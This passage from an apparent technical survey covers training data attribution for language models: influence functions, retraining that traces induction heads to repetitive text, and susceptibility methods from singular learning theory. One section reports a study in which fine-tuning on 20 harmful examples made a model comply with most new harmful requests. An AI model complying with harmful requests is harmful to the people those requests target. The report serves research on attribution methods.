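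Matlin and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over groups of documents. They used OLMo3-7B, whose training data are public, and a classifier that assigns each web document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which makes 576 groups. They sampled 10,000 documents from nearly every group, 5.68 million in total. Averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller if the errors in the individual scores are independent, but it does not reduce errors that the whole group shares.

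At this scale they used TrackStar, which compresses the gradients and uses a simpler approximation of the curvature than EK-FAC does. Like Ruis's team, they computed gradients for the questions on a fine-tuned version of the model and gradients for the documents on the base version, assuming that fine-tuning does not change the relevant curvature.

They compared four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA has questions about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two come from the MMLU benchmark and test knowledge, one of the social sciences and one of science and technology (STEM). For each test, the 576 averages form a profile of the text that supports it.

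| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile | Score of the literature and customer support group | Extra accuracy lost in unlearning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.00 | 1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 |

The profiles of the three tests other than SocialIQA resembled one another, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86, while SocialIQA's profile differed. The text that supported answers about the social sciences was therefore more like the text that supported science questions than the text that supported social reasoning. Literature, pages about social life, customer support and question-and-answer forums supported SocialIQA, whereas technical documentation was the strongest format for the other tests.

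The second column of figures shows how many standard deviations each group is above or below the average group. The group that the classifier labeled as both literature and customer support is so extreme that it accounts for over two-fifths of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. But based on the published figures, leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to only about 0.35, still far below the correlations among the other three.

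To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. They compared unlearning the most influential documents in a topic with unlearning random documents from the same topic. The last column gives the median difference in lost accuracy across 72 such comparisons. Unlearning the influential documents clearly reduced accuracy more on SocialIQA. The difference was too small to be convincing on the two MMLU tests, and unlearning random documents reduced accuracy slightly more on ARC-Challenge.

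The check succeeded for one test out of four. It also held the topic constant, so it supports the ranking of documents within a topic more directly than the contrast between topics such as literature and software documentation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an account of the project by the institute that built the model, cautions against using the result as a recipe, for example by adding more literature to improve social reasoning.

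### Tests with known training data

The least favourable results for influence functions come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on datasets they had mixed themselves, so they knew which examples ought to matter. One dataset had 20 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers and 230 harmless examples. After training on it, Llama complied with about 90% of new harmful requests. To find the training example that most influenced such an answer, they tried three influence methods, which picked a harmful example only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time. Random picks would have been harmful 8% of the time. They picked a harmful example 97.7% of the time by comparing the model's internal activity on the training example and on the answer.

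Li and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The approximate inverse may be little better than no inverse at all. When the added constant on the diagonal dominates, the calculation reduces to comparing gradients.
- Gradients can be unstable during fine-tuning, and it is hard to tell when a model has converged.
- A change in parameters may not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters about equally far, but only the harmful data made it comply.

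The last argument is weaker than the others because an influence function multiplies the movement by the gradient of the answer. The result depends on the movement's direction as well as its size, so two movements of equal length can have opposite effects.

Other reasons for caution are that the three methods did not include EK-FAC and that the models learned through small added matrices instead of all their parameters. Finding text that resembles an answer is also a different task from finding text that caused it. Li and colleagues addressed this last point by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by comparing internal activity worked better on two of three datasets. Ruis and colleagues, however, obtained a favourable result with EK-FAC in a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the most influential examples and retraining lowered accuracy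 more than removing random examples or those with the most similar gradients.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test that covers pretraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that their filters had matched to a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences had probably taught it the answer. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by their influence on a correct example minus their influence on an incorrect one, then checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

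In the largest model, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35%. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction, did best on grammar, while TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without curvature consistently did worst, which suggests that the inverse helps. For reflexives, however, a standard keyword search found the right sentences every time.

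Many of the apparent misses were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can still teach a model that "his" refers to "boy". For facts, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names that the fact links, such as Paris without France. Some of these may be errors, because the method also favoured very short fragments that happened to contain a name. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

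### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Researchers can test an influence function by removing one document and retraining, but this randomness makes the result very hard to interpret. Suppose the loss on an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a document raises it by 0.001 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 40,000 runs with the document and 40,000 without it.

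Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that such tests are "not broken, just noisy". They propose that an influence function should predict how the distribution of possible models shifts when the data change, not the result of a single training run. In practice, one would train several models, adjust each by the estimated effect of removing the data, and treat the results as a sample of the models that retraining would produce.

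This view also shows effects that an average would miss, such as a document that might leave the average answer unchanged but make the answers from different runs agree more closely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variation between runs of a small network that recognised handwritten digits, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

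They also proved that the usual formula does not require a single best solution. If training settles into a local minimum, with steps that shrink in a suitable way, the exact effect of reweighting an example approaches the influence function, except along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two was about 90% late in training.

The proof assumes that training runs long enough to converge, which is doubtful for a language model that sees most of its text once, and all the experiments used small networks. Noise between runs also doesn't explain Li's results, because those tests measured whether the methods could find known examples and did not depend on one retraining run matching another. The argument is more helpful for groups of documents. Removing a large group usually has a bigger effect than removing one document, so detecting the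 effect takes fewer runs.

### Which part of the model changed

An influence score adds up effects across all the parameters in the calculation. In the two-parameter example, the document acted entirely through the first parameter. A document with a training gradient of (0, 1/6) would act entirely through the second and have the same influence, −0.5.

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, Grosse and colleagues could split each influence score by layer. On average, influence was spread about evenly across layers, but the middle layers accounted for more of the abstract connections between documents and answers, while the lowest and highest layers were more sensitive to exact wording. This split does not identify a circuit, because each layer contains thousands of neurons and many overlapping features.

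Both Grosse's and Ruis's teams also calculated influence only through the MLP layers and held the attention layers fixed, so they could not find the documents that shaped an induction head. Even without this restriction, Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss how complex circuits form, because the calculation describes small changes around the finished model. A document that helped a circuit form early in training could have almost no influence by the end. Some researchers have since narrowed the calculation to the parameters of a single attention head, or measured influence on a concept instead of on an answer.

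## Retraining after removing or repeating chosen text

To test an influence score directly, researchers retrain the model from the same starting parameters on the same text in the same order, but remove or repeat the passages being tested. If this changes an attention head or feature much more than doing the same to an equal amount of randomly chosen text, those passages had a causal effect on it.

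Few researchers retrain large models this way, because every comparison takes at least one new training run. Training Pythia's 160-million-parameter model to step 800, when it already has induction heads, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Fully training the smallest OLMo 2 model takes about 15,000 times as many. Researchers also need the original training text in its original order, which most developers don't publish.

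### Tracing one head to its training text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) limited the computation needed by using the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and studying attention heads that form early in training. They traced induction heads and previous-token heads, which supply the information about preceding tokens that induction heads use.

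They scored each induction head from 0 to 1 by its attention in the usual test with repeated random sequences. For each model, they then chose one strong head and found the period in which it formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, they studied steps 1,000 to 1,999.

They then adapted the influence function. Instead of the loss on an answer, they used a measure f of how well the head does its job. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for the token it should copy. They also limited the calculation to the head's own parameters, θ_h:

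$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on the head} = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

Here L(z) is the loss on passage z, and H_h is the curvature for the head's parameters. A positive value means extra weight on the passage would strengthen the head. In the earlier two-parameter example, if a head consisted only of the second parameter, the document with a gradient of (2, 0) would have no influence on that head, however much the document changed the rest of the model. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects, such as a passage that helps an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on.

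Chen and colleagues scored every passage in the chosen period, about 0.7 to 1.2 million per model, and retrained the models with the top-ranked ones deleted or duplicated. They deleted a passage by ignoring its gradient and duplicated passages by inserting extra copies at a chosen step. They usually changed at most 10% of the passages, though the duplicates for the largest model's induction head came to 12%. For comparison, they deleted or inserted the same number of random passages.

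At all four model sizes, deletion delayed or weakened both kinds of head, duplication made them form sooner, and the random changes had little effect. The head score measures only where a head attends, so the researchers also ablated the 14-million-parameter model's induction head and measured how much the correct token's score fell. The treatments ranked in the same order on this test.

Passages chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads in the same model. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, so the score of a single head may not reflect how well the whole model copies.

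### The text that speeds up induction heads

The top-ranked passages were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX (a typesetting language), XML, source code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". One was an XML file of colour settings in which each entry contained a long encoded string much like the one before. A model can predict much of a file like this by copying from the previous entry.

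Chen and colleagues also inserted passages that matched the top-ranked ones in subject area, entropy, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. These passages strengthened the head less, so repetition alone did not account for the effect. Passages chosen only for their effect on the head's attention also worked less well. The most effective text therefore seems to train a head both to find the right token and to copy it.

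The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 passages that most influenced the smallest model, and write programs to generate new text from the templates. Adding this synthetic text raised the head scores in models of every size.

| Pythia model | Synthetic passages added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
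| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Templates from the largest model's own top passages raised its score only to 0.521, so the useful patterns do not seem to depend on model size. All these scores come from the end of the period in which the heads form, so a higher score could mean that a head formed sooner rather than that it ended up stronger.

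### Speed or outcome

Saying that text caused a head can mean that the head would never have formed without the text, or only that it would have formed later. The Pythia experiments mainly support the second, weaker claim. Head scores ended at about the same level whether Chen and colleagues deleted the top passages or duplicated them. The score also kept rising when they ignored a random 95% of the passages during the period when the head forms.

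This can be consistent with another of their findings, that the top 10% of passages carry up to half of the total positive influence, if most text pushes the head in the same direction and some of it pushes much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head forms after a total push of 100 units and that each training step supplies 0.1 units, so the head forms after 1,000 steps. Deleting the passages that supply half of the push delays it until step 2,000, and duplicating them brings it forward to about step 667, but it forms in all three cases. Ignoring a random 95% of the text leaves the mixture unchanged, so the remaining 5% still pushes in the same average direction, with more noise.

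Influential passages were also spread evenly through training. When influential passages from earlier or later steps replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500, they worked about as well, so the sudden rise in the head's score did not depend on an unusual batch of text.

Preventing induction heads altogether requires removing the pattern they rely on wherever it occurs. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer models with 3 million parameters and changed how much certain tokens counted in the loss, mainly tokens that a model can predict by induction. They trained four models with each weighting. When these tokens counted for nothing, induction heads almost never formed. When they counted two or four times as much as normal, the heads formed sooner and had higher scores. Models usually had one induction head with the normal weighting, but often had three when the tokens counted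 four times as much.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) instead varied the share of natural passages that contained a repeated word pair. In its two-layer models with 50 million parameters, a higher share had no significant effect on when induction heads started to form, but they then developed faster and ended up stronger. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens. Deleting a tenth of Pythia's passages probably left more than enough repetition for the heads to form.

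Chen and colleagues also ranked training text for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 A100 GPU-hours. The top passages included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and search phrases that followed a common template. They suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition, but OLMo 2 also had different training data, which could explain the difference. They did not retrain these models, so it is unknown whether the passages affected the heads.

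### Induction heads and in-context learning

In the Pythia experiments, in-context learning improved when duplicated text strengthened the induction heads and worsened when deletions weakened them. Chen and colleagues measured it with almost the same loss-based score as Olsson's team. They call the results direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but concede that hidden confounders remain possible.

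Changing the text in these experiments changed both the heads and the score. The text may have improved in-context learning through the heads, or it may have separately trained the heads and some other way of using context. For instance, an XML file with many similar entries gives a model practice at both copying strings and following a template.

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) makes the second possibility more plausible. Parallel structures are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. Removing them from the pretraining text lowered models' accuracy at learning tasks from examples in the prompt by 51.1% relative to normal training, while removing random tokens instead lowered it by 1.5%. Parallel structures also mattered more than repeated phrases, so exact repetition is not the only pattern in text that can teach in-context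 learning.

A better test would weaken the heads while still letting the model learn other ways to use context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a training method called HAPAX, which uses ordinary text but leaves out of the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the passage. If "Orla Finch" appeared twice, the second "Finch" would stay in the input, but the model would not be trained to predict it. The method removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

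At the end of training, the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained one. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Losing a third of the training signal did not explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, a model that had skipped the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the normal model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model's accuracy was 13.3%.

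Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce a new answer, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal model 20.6%. In some tasks the correct answer could appear among the examples, so a model could succeed by copying. When the examples excluded the correct answer, the HAPAX model did better, scoring 22.1% against the normal model's 15.1%. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time.

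The loss-based score, by contrast, got worse as the HAPAX model trained. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the two models scored similarly and the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared. The usual score therefore mostly measures copying, which would explain why it changed along with the heads in the Pythia experiments.

The HAPAX models could still copy to some extent, so the results do not show that induction heads are useless for these tasks. Accuracy was low on many tasks. The main comparison had one training run per method, but further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

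Other heads may explain why the ability survived. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of individual tokens. Models use these heads for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers ablated ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave models extra training in copying by adding snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by the same 20 tokens, while keeping total computation fixed. This did not consistently improve learning from examples in the prompt for models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

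Induction heads still contributed to those tasks. Ablating the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer cut the billion-parameter model's score by 19.5% after natural training and 14.5% after training with the copying snippets. Ablating random heads cut it by 4.0% and 2.6%. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text makes models rely more on a few induction heads. The added snippets displaced some natural text and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 14.1 to 14.9, which could have hidden a benefit from them.

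The causal evidence is therefore good for predictions a model can make by copying, but much weaker for Olsson's claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in general.

### Refusal, a behaviour without a known circuit

Chen's method needs a known component to trace. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted it to a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, for which they had no complete circuit. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected 75 sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a regression that predicts refusal from these features:

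$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

X contains the features' activity on each prompt, and Y contains the log-probability of the refusal phrase "I can't". The constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large. Each weight in W shows whether a feature predicts refusal or compliance, given the other features' activity.

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals, Habibi and colleagues simulated a single training update and estimated how W would change. An update can change W by altering either the features' activity or the model's tendency to refuse. As expected, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature related to religious and ethnic groups.

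They then fine-tuned new models without the examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. Accuracy on 200 test prompts was 79.5% after fine-tuning on all the examples, 80.0% when an automatic rule chose which examples to remove, and 84.0% when people chose from the flagged examples after reviewing them. The gain from human review was nine prompts over fine-tuning on all the examples. The original model scored 85.0% but refused only 74% of harmful prompts, compared with 96% for the model fine-tuned after human review.

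Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model per condition and did not test removing an equal number of random examples. The regression also approximated the model only crudely. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers measured how often the retrained models refused, but not whether the features' links to refusal had shifted as predicted, so their experiment provides much less evidence about mechanisms than the Pythia experiments do.

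## Measuring how internal structure responds to a change in data

A susceptibility is an estimate of how one part of a model would respond if a certain kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. It is made from a single checkpoint, whereas retraining tests one change to the data at a time. It resembles an influence function, but it usually measures the effect on a component, such as an attention head, instead of on an answer. The idea rests on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

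### How tightly the data hold a solution

Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two parameters, u + v. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the data fix only one of the two. The local learning coefficient, λ, extends this kind of counting to solutions of any shape. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume follows, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

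$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If the loss rises as u² in some direction, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum span a width proportional to ε^(1/2) in that direction, which adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ adds 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A model with three parameters therefore has a λ of 1.5 if the loss rises quadratically in all three, but 0.75 if the loss rises as u² + v⁴ and doesn't depend on the third. A lower λ means a simpler solution, even though the number of parameters is the same.

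Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead start from the trained parameters and run gradient descent with random noise added and a pull back towards the starting point, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They then calculate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the sampled settings} - \text{loss of the trained model}\big)$$

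where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. In directions that the data leave free, the sampler can wander without raising the loss.

Researchers can also measure the coefficient for a single attention head by varying only that head's parameters. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) did this throughout the training of a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Heads with similar functions had similar coefficient curves over training. In the second layer, heads with low final coefficients mostly followed simple procedures such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with high ones had memorised many common token sequences. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code.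 Ablation confirmed that this head was more involved in predicting punctuation and symbols.

The estimates assume that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate for a transformer, but they expect the ranking of heads to be right.

### When more data favours a different solution

Bayesian inference doesn't pick a single parameter setting. It gives every setting a probability according to how well that setting fits the data, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy. Leaving out smaller terms,

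$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here L is the solution's average loss on the n examples. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows much faster than ln n, a better fit eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity.

In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 2.10 and a coefficient of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 80.

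| Examples, n | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,238 | 2,553 | simple |
| 5,000 | 10,670 | 10,681 | simple, narrowly |
| 10,000 | 21,184 | 20,737 | complex |

The preference changes at about 5,100 examples, although neither solution has changed. In Varma's account of grokking, by contrast, the threshold between memorising and generalising circuits arises because memorising becomes less efficient with every new example.

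If two solutions fit equally well, the first term cancels and the simpler one is favoured by odds of roughly n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to 1.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes estimated coefficients that jump at particular moments in training, as new internal structure forms. These jumps resemble the switch in the table, but they occur as one network trains, whereas the formula compares datasets of different sizes. Treating the two as the same phenomenon means assuming that training for longer has the same effect as adding examples.

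### The response of one component

Suppose the training data are a mixture in which a share h comes from some new source, such as legal documents, and the rest from the original text. Let φ be the rise in average loss when only one component's parameters move away from their trained values. The component's susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as h increases from zero:

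$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \Delta L)$$

ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original text. The second expression makes the method practical because a researcher can estimate the covariance by sampling around the existing model, without training on the new mixture. The new source can even be a single token in its context.

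The table shows an invented head in its trained setting and in two nearby ones.

| Setting | Average loss | φ | Loss on one token | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearby | 2.02 | 0.02 | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| Further away | 2.04 | 0.04 | 3.64 | 1.60 |

If the three settings are equally likely, the covariance is 0.004 and the susceptibility is −0.004. Changes that damage the head in general also make this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive susceptibility would suggest that the head lowers the token's probability.

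Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Structural Inference*, note that a form of influence function is a special case of it. If φ is the loss on a test example instead of a component's effect on the loss, the same covariance estimates another example's influence on that test example.

### Word boundaries and the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They measured each head's response to tokens from many kinds of text, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in these responses.

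The first pattern, which all the heads shared, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings and from spaces, so the model's responses were organised mainly around word boundaries.

The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. These heads helped predict the second word of a repeated pair, while the other heads tended to suppress it. The same separation appeared in all four training runs. Earlier studies had already identified the circuit from where its heads attend, so this is a successful check of the method against a known result. A third pattern involved closing brackets, but its match with the known bracket-matching heads was less clear.

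*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked the responses across checkpoints of the same model. Responses to repeated pairs changed little for about 2,000 steps, then grew slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they began to grow quickly. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while induction heads were forming, the second pattern's share of the variation among repeated pairs rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

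The researchers also mapped the tokens, placing two tokens close together if the heads responded to them similarly. By step 9,000, one group of tokens had separated from the main body. It then gradually reattached and formed a shape like a fin. The group contained spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, perhaps because its unusual tokenizer produced so many of them, but nobody has identified the mechanism. The mapping method, UMAP, can distort long distances, so the overall shape of a map is weaker evidence than which tokens lie close together.

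Wang and Murfet later tested whether the fin depends on the training data. They trained a new model on text with runs of spaces reduced to single spaces, and the fin lost its coherent shape. They then trained another on text with long runs of closing curly brackets, and a similar fin formed for brackets. Both edits were simple and made by hand, so the results show that such structure depends on the text, but not that researchers can use susceptibilities to pick the right edit.

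### Hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They measured each attention head's response to 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 parts of the training data, and grouped tokens that produced similar responses, which gave 510 clusters.

Many clusters reflected a token's function rather than its spelling. An asterisk that meant multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked italics. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

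Gordon and colleagues compared these clusters with sparse autoencoder features, which come from a model's activity rather than its response to parameter changes. They found a matching feature for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. They used features from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model because none were available for the smaller one, and this mismatch could have lowered the match rate. The method also puts each token in only one cluster, while several features are usually active on a token at once. They take the result as a sign that the two methods find similar structure, but warn against reading it as a one-to-one correspondence.

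In larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, responses were also more similar within the clusters than within random groups of tokens. However, a new search in those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models may spread their responses over more patterns, or the sampling may be less accurate in them.

### Choosing data to produce an internal change

If susceptibilities predict how a shift in the data changes a model's components, researchers can run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let the vector Δh describe changes to the data, Δμ the resulting changes in the components, and χ the matrix of responses. Then

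$$\Delta\mu = \chi\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta h = \chi^{\dagger}\,\Delta\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest data change that achieves the target when an exact solution exists. In an invented case with two data patterns and two structures,

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A data shift of 0.05 changes the first structure by 0.1, but the second needs a shift of 0.2 to change by the same amount. Weakly responding structures therefore need large shifts, and an estimate based on tiny shifts is less reliable for large ones. If a structure's response is zero, no reweighting of these patterns will change it.

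In a real response matrix, every data pattern can affect every component. A standard decomposition finds combinations of tokens that pair with combinations of heads, as in the example. To target the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used the pair corresponding to the second pattern in Baker's results. That pattern determined which tokens to reweight, and by how much, in the retraining experiment in the previous section.

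Giving the tokens zero weight in the loss made the heads' final responses to repeated pairs about a tenth as large as after normal training. In one model of each kind, the second pattern accounted for 0.98% of all variation with zero weight and 2.96% with normal training. Giving the tokens extra weight raised the final responses only slightly but made them grow noticeably sooner. Removing the tokens from the loss also altered responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted. The models trained with altered token weights also had a higher loss on ordinary text than the normal model.

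Şahin's team suppressed induction heads with a simpler rule based only on repeated pairs, so Wang and Murfet's experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find the tokens. Estimating enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

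### Two ways to check brackets

A harder test is to steer a model towards one of two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "())(", so a model could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

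With equal losses, the free-energy formula favours whichever algorithm has the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one algorithm's coefficient more than the other's. They measured the susceptibility of 30 trained models to 1,024 training strings, and compared the three models closest to checking nesting with the three closest to counting. Two kinds of string stood out:

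- "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They should raise the coefficient of the nesting algorithm and favour counting.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. They should raise the coefficient of the counting algorithm and favour nesting.

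Both algorithms reject both kinds of string, so adding them gives a model no direct evidence about the right rule. For each kind, Wang and Murfet replaced some of the other incorrect strings with copies of about 18,000 to 19,000 new ones, then trained 100 models.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
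| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted. They raised the nesting algorithm's coefficient, barely changed the counting algorithm's, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the models in the intended direction. They were meant to do this by raising the counting algorithm's coefficient, but both coefficients fell, and the nesting algorithm's fell further.

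Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a linear estimate. The changes removed over a third of the original incorrect strings in one dataset and about two-thirds in the other. The retraining is good evidence that the selected strings affect which algorithm a model learns. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because one of the two results arose in a way the theory did not predict, and because the comparison was with the original data rather than with data containing the same number of copies of randomly chosen strings.

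### Whether training behaves like Bayesian inference

These predictions about retrained models assume that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and count their own results as further evidence for it. The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the parameters and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason, before looking at the evidence, to expect methods like gradient descent to prefer solutions with many free directions.

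*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy with networks trained by Adam. The two agree once the researchers discard training runs that got stuck at poor solutions. The Bayesian calculation has no stuck runs because, given enough time, noise always lets it escape poor solutions. The theory may therefore describe where successful training ends up better than whether training succeeds.

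The assumption matters less when researchers use susceptibilities only to describe an existing model. Sampling near a checkpoint shows which nearby parameter changes keep the loss low, regardless of how training reached that checkpoint. But a susceptibility describes the posterior, not the effect of further training, as Truong (2026) stresses in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong perturbed training itself by tripling the weight decay for 200 steps in small transformers learning modular addition, then compared the result with an otherwise identical continuation. The responses were highly repeatable after 500 steps, with 93% reliability by his measure. Repeating the experiment with a small change to the data instead would test susceptibilities directly, by comparing the predicted response with what happens as training continues.

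### Geometry and causal effects in Pythia-1B

The susceptibility studies above all come from one research group, Timaeus. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests the underlying theory from outside the group. If the data tightly constrain a component's parameters, changing them should change the model's predictions, and so should removing the component. Geometric and ablation measures should therefore identify the same components and change at the same points in training.

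Ji and colleagues gave Pythia's billion-parameter model strings of nested brackets of several types and measured how accurately it predicted each closing bracket. They first identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions alone. When they removed the information these components stored about open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. They then measured the geometry of all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers at all 154 checkpoints.

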